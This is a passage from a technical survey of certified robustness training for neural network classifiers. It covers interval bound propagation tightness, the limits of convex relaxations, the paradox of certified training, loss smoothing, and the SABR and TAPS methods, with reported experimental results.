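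The two-class network shows this. Let t be the weight of x1 in logit B, originally 1. For t between 0 and 1, the true worst-case margin at (2, 1) is 2 − 1.5t, the IBP bound is 2 − 2.5t, and the tightness ratio is (2 − t)/(2 + t). Lowering t to 0.5 raises the ratio from 1/3 to 0.6 and the IBP bound from −0.5 to 0.75, so IBP can now certify the input (2, 1). It also moves the decision boundary, so the input (2, −0.5), which the original network assigned to class B, is now assigned to class A.

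Other weights avoid this loss of tightness. If the logits are ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2), the margin is x2 everywhere, as it was in the original network wherever both units were active. IBP bounds this margin exactly because x1 no longer reaches it through two paths that cancel. Whether training can find such weights in a large network depends on how many sign constraints they must satisfy.

An exact bound on two linear layers requires all paths between the same input and output to agree in sign, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in a d×d product can be chosen freely. To prove this limit, Mao and colleagues consider two inputs, two outputs and one hidden neuron, with no zero weights. Four paths run through that neuron. Each of the four weights appears in exactly two of them, so the product of the four paths' contributions is a square and must be positive. If the bound is exact, each contribution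 has the same sign as the corresponding entry of W_2W_1. Every 2×2 block of that matrix therefore contains an even number of negative entries.

Once the signs in one row and one column are fixed, each remaining sign follows from three known ones. Equivalently, each input and each output has a sign, and the sign of each entry is the product of the two. Any two outputs must therefore respond in the same direction to every input or in opposite directions to every input. With three or more classes, this severely restricts what the logits can express. Zero weights and inactive ReLU units loosen the restriction because they remove paths, and IBP training produces many of both. Gowal and colleagues found extremely sparse filters in the first layer of their trained networks and concluded that IBP strongly limits a network's capacity.

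### A theorem about the direction of training

Mao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the certified loss pushes the tightness ratio up. Let R(ε) be the average certified loss at radius ε, so that R(0) is the clean loss, and let ∇ denote the gradient with respect to the weights. For a deep linear network with cross-entropy loss, they show that

⟨∇(R(ε) − R(0)), ∇τ⟩ ≤ 0.

The inner product on the left is between two directions in weight space. It is never positive, so a very small gradient step that reduces the extra loss from perturbations does not reduce τ.

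The theorem assumes that input values lie between −1 and 1 and that the tightness ratio is the same for every pair of input and output. It also requires the exact sensitivities to change much more slowly than the IBP ones. If E is an entry of |W_L···W_1| and B is the corresponding entry of |W_L|···|W_1|, the condition is

‖∇E‖/E ≤ c · ‖∇B‖/B,

and a value of c up to 1/(1 + 4M) suffices, where M is the largest row sum of the exact matrix. For M = 1, the relative gradient of E may be at most a fifth of that of B. For M = 10, it may be at most about a fortieth.

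The proof uses τ = E/B. If E barely changes, raising τ means shrinking B, which narrows the IBP box and reduces the extra loss. The limit on c keeps changes in the ordinary logits from outweighing this effect. Mao and colleagues have formalised the proof in Lean, a proof checker.

These are strong assumptions. Real networks have different ratios for different outputs, and the theorem leaves out the clean loss, which can move the weights in the opposite direction. The theorem explains why tightness should increase, but the size of the increase has to be measured.

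### Tightness after training

Mao and colleagues measured the local tightness of a four-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD, IBP and three other methods. COLT uses a tighter relaxation than IBP, IBP-R adds interval bounds to adversarial training as a weak penalty, and SABR propagates only a small box inside the perturbation ball. They took the accuracies for COLT and IBP-R from earlier publications.

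| Training | Radius | Tightness ratio | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
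| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

After PGD training at 2/255, the IBP box is about a thousand times too wide. After IBP training, it is only 25% too wide at 2/255 and about 2% too wide at 8/255. Gowal and colleagues had seen the same effect in certified accuracy. For their IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, interval bounds certified 31.56% of the test images, and the much slower exact solver certified only 32.04%.

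Clean accuracy falls with each increase in tightness in both halves of the table. Certified accuracy does not change as consistently. At 2/255, the IBP-R network's box is about thirty times too wide, yet its certified accuracy is 10.7 points higher than the IBP network's. This is possible because Mao and colleagues certified their networks with a complete verifier, which can prove robustness where interval bounds fail. At 8/255, the two methods with tightness ratios near 1 have the highest certified accuracy.

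A wider range of radii gave the same picture. Mao and colleagues trained a three-layer network at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05. The ratio rose with the radius to about 0.98 for IBP and SABR, while PGD training hardly changed it. Up to a radius of 0.005, the stronger regularisation lowered certified accuracy as well as clean accuracy. From 0.01 upwards, it raised certified accuracy. (The standard radii 2/255 and 8/255 are about 0.008 and 0.031.)

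The size of the propagated box mattered more than the radius of the certificate. When Mao and colleagues shrank the box in SABR at a radius of 2/255, standard and certified accuracy both improved until the box was 0.4 times its full size, at which point the tightness ratio fell below 0.5. IBP training at small radii therefore makes the bounds tighter than a complete verifier needs, which reduces the network's accuracy.

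### Why wide networks benefit more than deep ones

Deeper networks can usually fit their training data better. To test whether this holds under IBP training, Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255. They measured how well each network fit the certified loss by the share of training images that IBP could certify. That share peaked at seven layers and then dropped. The tightness ratio fell quickly up to seven layers and then rose.

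Mao and colleagues attribute the decline in fit to regularisation. Beyond some depth, training has to remove so much cancellation that the resulting network fits the data worse than a shallower one. This explanation is consistent with the popularity of seven-layer networks in certified training. But deep networks are also harder to optimise for other reasons, and the experiment does not separate these from the effect of the interval bound.

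By contrast, as the width of CNN7 grew from half to sixteen times the standard, the share of certified training images kept rising, with diminishing returns, while the tightness ratio fell gradually. Extra neurons lower the starting ratio less than extra layers do, and let a network use separate neurons for features that would otherwise share paths and cancel.

Widening the network mostly produced small gains on test images. Doubling the width of CNN7 raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 55.85% to 56.18% with IBP, and from 60.87% to 62.03% with IBP-R. At 8/255, it lowered the IBP result from 34.17% to 33.98%. The gain was much larger for a narrow fully connected network with six hidden layers on MNIST. At radius 0.1, widening each layer from 100 to 400 neurons raised certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89%. The bounds became somewhat looser, with the tightness ratio falling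 from 0.871 to 0.803, but certified accuracy still rose because the wider network could fit the data much better.

### Penalties that make exact verification faster

Training can also reduce the work a complete verifier has to do. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) started from adversarial training, then added an l1 penalty and removed very small weights to reduce the number of variables in the verification problem. They also substituted zero or the identity for ReLU units that almost never change state, which reduced the number of cases to check.

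Their last measure penalises unstable ReLUs directly. For a unit with input limits l and u, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + l·u).

The product l·u is negative when the limits have opposite signs, so the penalty is close to 1 for a clearly unstable unit and close to −1 for a clearly stable one. The limits come from interval arithmetic, which identifies every unstable unit but also counts some stable ones as unstable. In the third layer of the MNIST networks, plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable units by 128.5%. Xiao and colleagues reduced the overestimate to under 37% by cancelling matching terms that pass through units known to be active.

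The table gives their results on MNIST at radius 0.1, where each row adds one measure to those above it.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial training only | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| l1 penalty | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| removal of small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| removal of ReLUs that rarely switch | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
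| penalty on unstable ReLUs | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 s |

The solver had an hour per image for the first row, which covers only 100 images, and two minutes per image for the other rows. Sparse weights account for most of the improvement, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues still include an l1 penalty in their search because it has been useful in certified training. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) applies a related idea outside robustness, using penalties computed from IBP bounds to train networks that stand in for other models.

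On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty on unstable units nearly tripled certified accuracy, from 7.09% to 20.27%, but clean accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45% and accuracy under attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. The network probably became less robust, even though the solver finished far more proofs in time. The IBP-trained network of Gowal and colleagues had higher clean accuracy (49.49%) and certified accuracy (32.04%) at this radius than the penalized network. The penalty makes proofs easier to find, but it does not reward a positive worst-case margin, as the IBP loss does directly.

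## What tighter relaxations can certify and why they are hard to train with

IBP training can make a network's interval bounds nearly exact, but on some very simple tasks no choice of weights makes them good enough. Mirman and colleagues proved this for three points on a line, where −2 and 2 have label −1 and 0 has label 1. The sign of the network's output is its prediction. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so each point could be robust at every radius below 1. However, there is no feedforward ReLU network of any size or shape for which IBP certifies all three points at every such radius.

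The proof starts at the boundaries between the points, −1 and 1. The output must be negative just below −1 and positive just above it, so it is 0 at −1, and likewise at 1. Mirman and colleagues show that if a ReLU network has the same output at two points, the IBP box of some interval strictly between them contains that output. Some interval inside (−1, 1) therefore has an IBP box that contains 0, so IBP cannot certify the middle point at the corresponding radius.

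The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) shows how IBP loses precision. It computes 1 − |x|, which is robust at all three points for every radius below 1. For inputs within ε of the middle point, 0, the output is at least 1 − ε. IBP bounds the two ReLU terms separately, so both can reach ε at once in its calculation, although only one can be positive for any given input. The resulting lower bound is 1 − 2ε, so IBP certifies the middle point only at radii below 0.5.

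Networks with one hidden layer have a stricter limit. It applies to points on a line spaced 2 apart with alternating labels −1 and 1, where the output must equal the label exactly at each point. For any radius α between 0 and 1, IBP cannot certify such a network at ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of these points. This rules out certifying 9 points at radius 0.5 or 25 points at radius 0.1. The output has to keep rising and falling, so its slope needs new positive and negative contributions along the line. A ReLU unit that switches on as x grows stays on for every larger x. Later contributions can cancel its contribution in the true slope, but IBP adds up the absolute values. One hidden layer is enough to classify any finite set of labelled points on a line robustly if no IBP proof is required.

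### Why intervals can still approximate any function

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves a theorem that seems to contradict this. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds on every box in the region are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box.

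The proof depends on how the network arranges its units. Consider the function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Two formulas for it are

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)).

For x between 0 and 2, IBP bounds the sum by [−1, 2] and the nested formula by its exact range, [0, 1]. In the nested formula, each ReLU cuts off the values on one side, so the interval cannot grow past the function's range. The general construction divides f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and clips each slice in this way. Each slice can add at most δ/2 of error, and only two slices at each end of the interval can add any.

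The theorems are compatible because only one of them allows a small error. Let f be 1 − |x| again. Its smallest value within radius ε of the middle point is 1 − ε, so a network with IBP error δ certifies the point whenever ε is below 1 − δ. For a radius of 0.99, any δ below 0.01 works. Every fixed radius below 1 has a network that works, but no single network works for all of them, since the margin shrinks to 0 as the radius approaches 1. The limit on one hidden layer does not conflict with the theorem either, because the construction uses more layers. According to Mirman and colleagues, *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) showed that two hidden layers are enough. That paper also extends the theorem beyond ReLU to a broad class of activation functions.

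The impossibility result is therefore a weak obstacle for image classifiers, which don't need a certificate at every radius up to the exact midpoint between two classes. The approximation theorem implies that for any accurate and robust network, there is an equally accurate one that IBP can certify almost as well as a complete verifier could certify the original. But the theorem gives no training method and no useful limit on the network's size, and translating an arbitrary network into a form suited to interval analysis is NP-hard.

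### Relaxations of an unstable ReLU

Tighter relaxations avoid much of the loss of precision by bounding each neuron with linear expressions in the previous layer, instead of numbers, and substituting backwards until only the inputs remain. Terms can then cancel before any absolute values are taken. In the two-class network from the first section, both units are active near (2, 1), so back-substitution reduces the margin to x2 and gives its exact minimum of 0.5, whereas IBP gave −0.5.

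Only unstable ReLUs still cause a loss. Let such a unit have input z between l and u, with l negative and u positive, and output y. IBP keeps 0 ≤ y ≤ u. The tighter methods replace the upper limit by the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u), and they differ in the lower limit:

- DeepZ uses a line parallel to the upper one, with slope u/(u − l).
- CROWN, which other researchers published independently as DeepPoly, uses either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ z, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines.
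- The triangle relaxation keeps both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. No convex set around a single ReLU can be smaller. The number of constraints can grow exponentially with depth.
- Multi-neuron relaxations enclose several units of a layer together, so they also record which outputs can occur at the same time.

α-CROWN is a refinement of CROWN. As *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes, it treats the slopes of the lower lines as adjustable parameters and tunes them by gradient descent, repeating the whole CROWN calculation at every step.

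*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the differences with a worked example. Two inputs, x1 and x2, each lie between −1 and 1. One ReLU unit receives x1 + x2 and another receives x1 − x2, so both unit inputs range from −2 to 2. The true range of the sum of the two outputs is 0 to 2.

| Relaxation | Limits on one unit's output y | Range computed for the sum |
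|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0 ≤ y ≤ 2 | 0 to 4 |
| DeepZ | z/2 ≤ y ≤ z/2 + 1 | −1 to 3 |
| CROWN | 0 ≤ y ≤ z/2 + 1 | 0 to 3 |
| Triangle | y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z/2 + 1 | 0 to 3 |
| Multi-neuron, both units together | joint constraints | 0 to 2 |

DeepZ has a better upper bound than IBP here but a worse lower bound. Calling one relaxation "tighter" than another is therefore usually an empirical claim about typical networks. One of the few exceptions is hBox, which uses the IBP rectangle for unstable units and exact formulas everywhere else, and is never looser than IBP.

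### The maximum of two numbers

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies which functions with finitely many linear pieces have at least one ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds exactly on every box. For functions of a single input, IBP can do this for all monotone functions. The triangle relaxation and CROWN with a fixed choice of lower line can also do it for all convex functions, such as |x|, and multi-neuron relaxations can do it for every piecewise linear function.

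With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on max(x, y). This function equals y + ReLU(x − y), and finding its range on a box is trivial, because it never decreases when x or y grows. For x and y between 0 and 1, the input of the ReLU lies between −1 and 1, so the upper line gives

y + ReLU(x − y) ≤ y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2.

At x = y = 1 this limit is 1.5, while the true maximum is 1.

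A cleverer network does not help. Any finite ReLU network for max(x, y) has a small neighbourhood around some point with x = y in which every unit either keeps its state or switches exactly on that line. Baader, Müller and colleagues show that within this neighbourhood a network with the single unit ReLU(x − y) has triangle bounds at least as tight. Since that simple network is already inexact, so is the original. No other relaxation that treats units one at a time can do better than the triangle. (Approximation within any δ remains possible, because the IBP theorem carries over to tighter relaxations.)

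Multi-neuron relaxations remove this obstacle, as Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show with the same example in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. Relaxing ReLU(x − y) jointly with the neuron that carries y adds the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y. Adding y to both sides gives max(x, y) ≤ 1. Repeating this step bounds the maximum of any number of inputs exactly. They also prove that every piecewise linear function can be represented by a network that a sufficiently strong multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly.

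However, the network in that proof clips its output to the exact range of the function, which is what a verifier is meant to compute. For a given network, the bounds from multi-neuron relaxations can still be arbitrarily loose. In one example, the true outputs of a ReLU layer form a set that includes (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). Any convex set containing these outputs also contains the midpoint. The following layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 on the true set but 0 at the midpoint. Scaling the last layer makes the error arbitrarily large. Relaxing several layers jointly has the same problem unless the relaxation covers the whole network at once. Mao, Zhang and Vechev have formalised their proofs in Lean. They suggest using multi-neuron relaxations for certified training but leave practical methods to future work.

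### Tighter bounds and worse results

Tight relaxations certify little on networks that were not trained for certification. Jovanović and colleagues used PGD to train a small convolutional network on MNIST at radius 0.3, and CROWN, the best of their five relaxations, certified 11.9% of test images. Yet training on IBP, the loosest of the five, usually gives the best results. Jovanović and colleagues call this the paradox of certified training, since one would expect CROWN to be the best bound to train on as well.

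They trained networks on each relaxation and certified each network with the same relaxation. The radii are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The tightness score in the table comes from a separate MNIST network with ordinary training. The score is the area under the curve of certified images against radius, so a higher score means tighter bounds.

| Relaxation | Tightness score | Loss is continuous | Loss is highly sensitive | Certified, MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 |
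|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | no | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | no | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | yes | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | yes | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | yes | 70.2% | out of memory |

Every alternative does worse than IBP on both datasets, though the order is not perfectly reversed. Across four datasets and several architectures, the only exception was a fully connected network that reached 41.1% with CROWN-IBP and 40.4% with IBP on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

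hBox's 3.1-point deficit to IBP on MNIST must come from gradient descent failing to find good enough weights. With the same weights, hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies, so the weights with the highest certified accuracy under IBP would do at least as well under hBox. The argument is incomplete for CROWN and DeepZ, since neither is tighter than IBP on every network, but the same explanation is plausible.

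### Jumps and sensitivity in the loss

The trouble with CROWN starts with its choice between two lower lines. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, illustrate it with a network that has one neuron and one adjustable weight w:

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1.

The input of the ReLU ranges from w − 1 to w + 1. If w is between −1 and 0, CROWN picks the lower line 0 and gives a lower bound of 1 for y. If w is between 0 and 1, it picks the other line and gives a lower bound of w. At w = 0 the bound drops from 1 to 0, although the true minimum is 1 on both sides. (IBP returns 1 throughout.)

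Just above w = 0, the gradient points toward a larger w, even though a slightly smaller one would immediately raise the bound to 1. Just below 0, a small step made to fit another image can make the bound drop sharply. A large network has many such thresholds, one wherever the lower and upper limits of a unit's input are equally far from zero.

hBox jumps at a different place. Suppose a network subtracts ReLU(x + w) from an identical copy of itself. While the unit is unstable, hBox treats the copies as unrelated, and its lower bound falls towards −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 the unit becomes stable, the formulas cancel, and the bound leaps to 0. In the experiments of Jovanović and colleagues, hBox had most of its jumps early in training, when many units were changing state, and CROWN went on having them later. IBP and DeepZ have none. As a unit becomes stable, the slope of the DeepZ lines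 approaches 0 or 1, which matches the stable unit.

DeepZ is hard to train with because of its sensitivity. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ along the gradient and examine the output bound as a function of δ. For IBP, this function is piecewise linear. DeepZ divides by u − l at every unstable unit, and both u and l depend on δ, so its bound is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can multiply from layer to layer. For a network with two hidden layers of M units, the degree is at most 6M², or 60,000 for 100 units per layer, though actual bounds may be much simpler. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

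The table alone is weak evidence for this account, because its five relaxations differ in many ways at once. To separate the number of jumps from tightness, Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened IBP before every ReLU layer. One version widened each interval by a constant ω on both sides. Others widened it by an amount that jumped between 0 and ω as the weights changed, either rarely or very often. The jumping versions were about equally tight, and all were tighter than the constant one. With ω = 1 on MNIST, the constant version certified 80.0%, the one with the fewest jumps 81.8%, and the one with the most 57.0%. With ω = 2, the results were 73.4%, 78.3% and 11.3%, and 11.3% is no better than always guessing the same digit. The benefit of tighter bounds outweighed the harm from a few jumps, but many jumps ruined training.

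Jovanović and colleagues tried modifying the relaxations themselves, but none of the modifications outperformed IBP. For example, CROWN no longer has jumps if it always uses the same lower line and extends that line to inactive units, but it becomes much looser and trains worse.

### CROWN-IBP and COLT

CROWN-IBP is a compromise between the two bounds. Full CROWN needs a separate back-substitution for each layer to find the limits on its ReLU inputs, so its compute time grows with the square of the depth. CROWN-IBP takes those limits from IBP and runs CROWN only once, for the final output, so its compute time is proportional to depth.

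This bound gives the poor results in the table above when it is used throughout training. The actual training method uses a weight β to move the loss from the CROWN-IBP bound to the plain IBP bound as the perturbation radius increases. The network thus has a tighter bound early on, when its interval boxes are widest, and a smoother loss later. According to Jovanović and colleagues, this combination can often outperform IBP. Kaulen and colleagues describe loss fusion, which saves further computation by bounding the loss directly instead of first bounding each difference between logits.

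Balunović and Vechev introduced COLT in 2020. It computes a convex region that contains all values a hidden layer can take, searches this region for a point that the remaining layers misclassify, and trains those layers on that point instead of minimising a bound on the output. It then moves one layer deeper and freezes the weights before that layer. In 2021 Mirman and colleagues still called COLT the state of the art on CIFAR-10, although the results in the previous section put it ahead of IBP at radius 2/255 but not at 8/255.

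### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues keep the tight relaxation and change the optimisation. They replace the loss at the current weights θ by its average over random changes to the weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e), where every entry of e is Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

Averaging turns the cliff in the one-neuron example into a slope, so the gradient near w = 0 points towards the better side. Balauca and colleagues prove that the averaged loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable if the original loss does not grow too fast, and that its local minima are shallower. The effect depends on σ. In a small three-layer network, a bad local minimum remained at σ = 0.000001 and disappeared at 0.00005, but at 0.0005 the loss was almost flat.

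No one can compute the average exactly, so Balauca and colleagues estimate it in two ways. The first, called PGPE, uses no gradients. It draws 128 random changes to the weights, evaluates the loss with each change added and then subtracted, and moves the weights in the directions that lowered the loss. The table shows the certified accuracy of a three-layer convolutional network with 5,000 to 7,000 weights. A complete verifier checked all networks, so the results don't depend on differences between the relaxations used for certification.

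| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

IBP gives the best result in every row with ordinary gradients, and CROWN does with PGPE. This supports the view that the optimiser causes the paradox. But the reversal is partly because PGPE makes IBP worse, and IBP with ordinary gradients still gives the best result at the two larger radii. PGPE also explores only 128 directions at a time out of several thousand.

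PGPE needs no gradient, so it can train on non-differentiable bounds. On a network with only 1,100 weights at MNIST radius 0.1, PGPE training reached 85.15% certified accuracy with α-CROWN and 85.00% with CROWN, compared with 82.46% for ordinary IBP training. It requires a very large amount of compute for networks of this size. One run on the three-layer MNIST network took 304 GPU hours, and some experiments ran for more than a week on eight GPUs.

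The second estimate, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the weights. This only doubles training time and is up to 40 times faster than PGPE. RGS works well, although its justification is weaker. A gradient taken beside a jump in the loss does not reflect the jump, so the average of these gradients is not in general the gradient of the averaged loss. The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. MTL-IBP, the strongest competitor here, minimises a weighted sum of an adversarial loss and the IBP loss.

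| Network | Weights | IBP | MTL-IBP | CROWN | CROWN with RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5 | 281,000 | 45.36% | 53.81% | 53.16% | 54.91% |
| CNN5-L (wider) | 1.25 million | not reported | 56.36% | not reported | 59.34% |
| CNN7 | 17.2 million | 55.99% | 63.24% | infeasible | infeasible |

On CNN5, CROWN beats plain IBP by almost eight points even without smoothing, so the paradox is not universal. At small radii, where IBP's strong regularisation reduces accuracy the most, a tight relaxation can outperform IBP with ordinary gradients. Smoothing adds less than two points. CROWN with RGS is the best method in the table when architectures are equal, and CNN5-L trained this way beats an IBP-trained CNN7 with almost fourteen times as many weights. But MTL-IBP still has the highest accuracy, because CROWN is too computationally demanding to use on the larger network.

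The advantage disappears at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CNN5 reached 25.25% with CROWN and RGS, against 29.12% with IBP. Starting from the IBP-trained weights raised the result to 29.25%, slightly below the 29.62% of MTL-IBP. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large perturbations make so many units unstable that a network needs stronger regularisation than CROWN provides.

Image classification has continued to use interval bounds since then. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls IBP the method of choice for certified training because it is easy to optimise. Training on tight bounds is used in control, where a network steers a physical system and must satisfy a condition over a whole region of states. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes training directly on the bounds of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that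 combines α-CROWN with case splitting. Training divides the region into smaller boxes and bounds each separately, which tightens the bounds further. For a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, the model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

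## Training on part of the interval bound, and the accuracy reached

Interval bounds are easy to train on, but training on them raises the tightness ratio above what a complete verifier needs, which lowers clean accuracy. Recent methods therefore use interval bound propagation (IBP) on only a small part of the perturbation ball, stop it after the first few layers, or give the IBP loss a small weight beside an adversarial loss. The resulting loss is usually closer to the true worst-case loss than the full IBP loss is, but it can fall below the true value, so it is not a sound bound.

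The certificates remain sound because a complete verifier checks the finished network without using the training loss. If the training loss underestimated the worst case, the verifier may find a counterexample or run out of time, which only lowers certified accuracy.

These methods depend more on the verifier. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) trained CIFAR-10 networks with varying amounts of IBP and checked them with interval bounds, DeepPoly, and MN-BaB, a complete verifier that combines multi-neuron relaxations with case splitting. After full IBP training, all three certified nearly the same share of images. Networks trained with less IBP were more accurate, but only MN-BaB could certify more images as a result. Its share rose before eventually falling as IBP was reduced, while the share certified by interval bounds dropped quickly and the share certified by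 DeepPoly dropped more slowly.

### SABR: a small box around an adversarial point

These experiments used SABR (small adversarial bounding regions). Its main setting is a number λ between 0 and 1. For each training image, a PGD attack searches the whole ball of radius ε for the input with the highest loss. The program then moves this point, if necessary, to within (1 − λ)ε of the image in every pixel, so that a box of radius λε around it fits inside the ball. IBP propagates this box through the network, and the worst-case logits give the loss as usual. SABR is the same as ordinary IBP training when λ = 1 and adversarial training when λ = 0.

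In the two-class network from the first section, the ball of radius 0.5 around (2, 1) has a true worst-case margin of 0.5, which an attack finds at (2, 0.5). With λ = 0.4, the small box has radius 0.2, and its centre moves to (2, 0.7) to keep the box inside the ball. In this box, IBP bounds logit A below by 2.3 and logit B above by 2.2, so the margin is at least 0.1. For the whole ball, the IBP bound on the margin is −0.5. The SABR bound here is 0.5 − λ, which falls linearly from the true value to the IBP value as the box grows. If the attack had missed the worst input, the small box might have excluded it, and the loss could have been too low.

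In a deep ReLU network, shrinking the box has a larger effect. A linear layer multiplies the box radius by a fixed factor, which Müller and colleagues measured at between 10 and 100 for most layers. At a ReLU layer, a small box leaves most inactive units inactive, so their output intervals have zero width, but a large box pushes many of their upper limits above zero. Müller and colleagues prove that a ReLU layer's average output radius grows more than proportionally with its input radius if negative unit inputs are more common than positive ones of the same size. Trained networks do tend to have more inactive units than active ones.

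The trained network's tightness also depends on box size. In the experiments of Mao and colleagues, the tightness ratio depended more on λε, the radius of the propagated box, than on the perturbation radius ε. Training with a large ε but a small box can therefore leave a network less tight than IBP training at the same ε would.

Müller and colleagues compared the resulting networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. On unperturbed images, 26.2% of ReLU units were active after IBP training, 35.9% after SABR and 36.5% after PGD. By this measure, the SABR network used nearly as much of its capacity as the adversarially trained one. Yet only 3.67% of its units were unstable under interval bounds over the full ball, compared with 1.18% for IBP and 65.5% for PGD. The SABR loss also conflicted less with ordinary accuracy than the IBP loss did. Its gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the gradient of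 the clean loss, compared with 0.56 for IBP, where 1 means identical directions.

At 2/255, SABR reached 62.84% certified accuracy and 79.24% clean accuracy, compared with the 52.85% and 66.84% published for IBP. At 8/255, SABR's clean accuracy was higher than IBP's (52.38% versus 48.94%), but its certified accuracy was nearly the same (35.13% versus 34.97%).

### TAPS: interval bounds first, then an attack

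SABR shrinks the input box, but IBP still accumulates overestimation through every layer. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAPS, which splits the network in two and stops the interval calculation at the split. IBP propagates the full ball through the first part, which gives a box of possible values at the split. A PGD attack then searches this box for values that the second part misclassifies. The box overestimates the worst case because it contains combinations of values that no input produces, but the attack may underestimate it by missing the worst point in the box.

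TAPS runs a separate attack for each wrong class and combines the highest logit differences into one cross-entropy loss. A single attack on the ordinary loss can end at a point that the network still classifies correctly, even when the box contains misclassified points. On MNIST at radius 0.3, training with a single attack collapsed when the second part had only one ReLU layer.

Training also needs a gradient from the attacked point back to the limits of the box, so that the first part can learn to narrow it. The search has no well-defined derivative with respect to these limits, and TAPS substitutes a simple rule. For a coordinate z between limits l and u, the gradient passed to the lower limit is

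max(0, 1 − (z − l) / (0.5 · (u − l))).

The lower limit's share of the gradient is 1 when the attack chooses a point at the lower limit, and falls to 0 when the point is at the middle of the interval. The upper limit follows the mirror-image rule. If l = 0, u = 1 and the attack chose z = 0.2, the lower limit receives 0.6 of the gradient and the upper limit none. COLT has no such link, so it never trains the early layers for narrow bounds.

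Mao and colleagues compared the training losses with exact worst-case losses on a small MNIST network. SABR's average error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was a fifth of SABR's. But estimating the worst case accurately is not enough to make a network certifiable. The full method multiplies the TAPS loss by the IBP loss and adjusts how much each contributes to the gradient. The table shows the results on MNIST at radius 0.3 as the weight on the TAPS gradient increased.

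| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Average verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 97.6% | 93.37% | 93.15% | 2.3 s |
| TAPS weight 5 | 97.94% | 94.01% | 93.62% | 6.9 s |
| TAPS weight 15 | 98.53% | 95.00% | 91.55% | 42.8 s |
| TAPS weight 20 | 98.75% | 94.33% | 82.67% | 73.7 s |
| TAPS alone | 98.5% | 94.50% | 17.50% | 817.1 s |

The last three rows cover only the test images that the verifier reached within two days. The network trained on TAPS alone withstood attacks on 94.5% of images, but the verifier could prove robustness for fewer than a fifth. The IBP term is therefore needed to keep the network simple enough to verify, even when it makes the loss a worse estimate.

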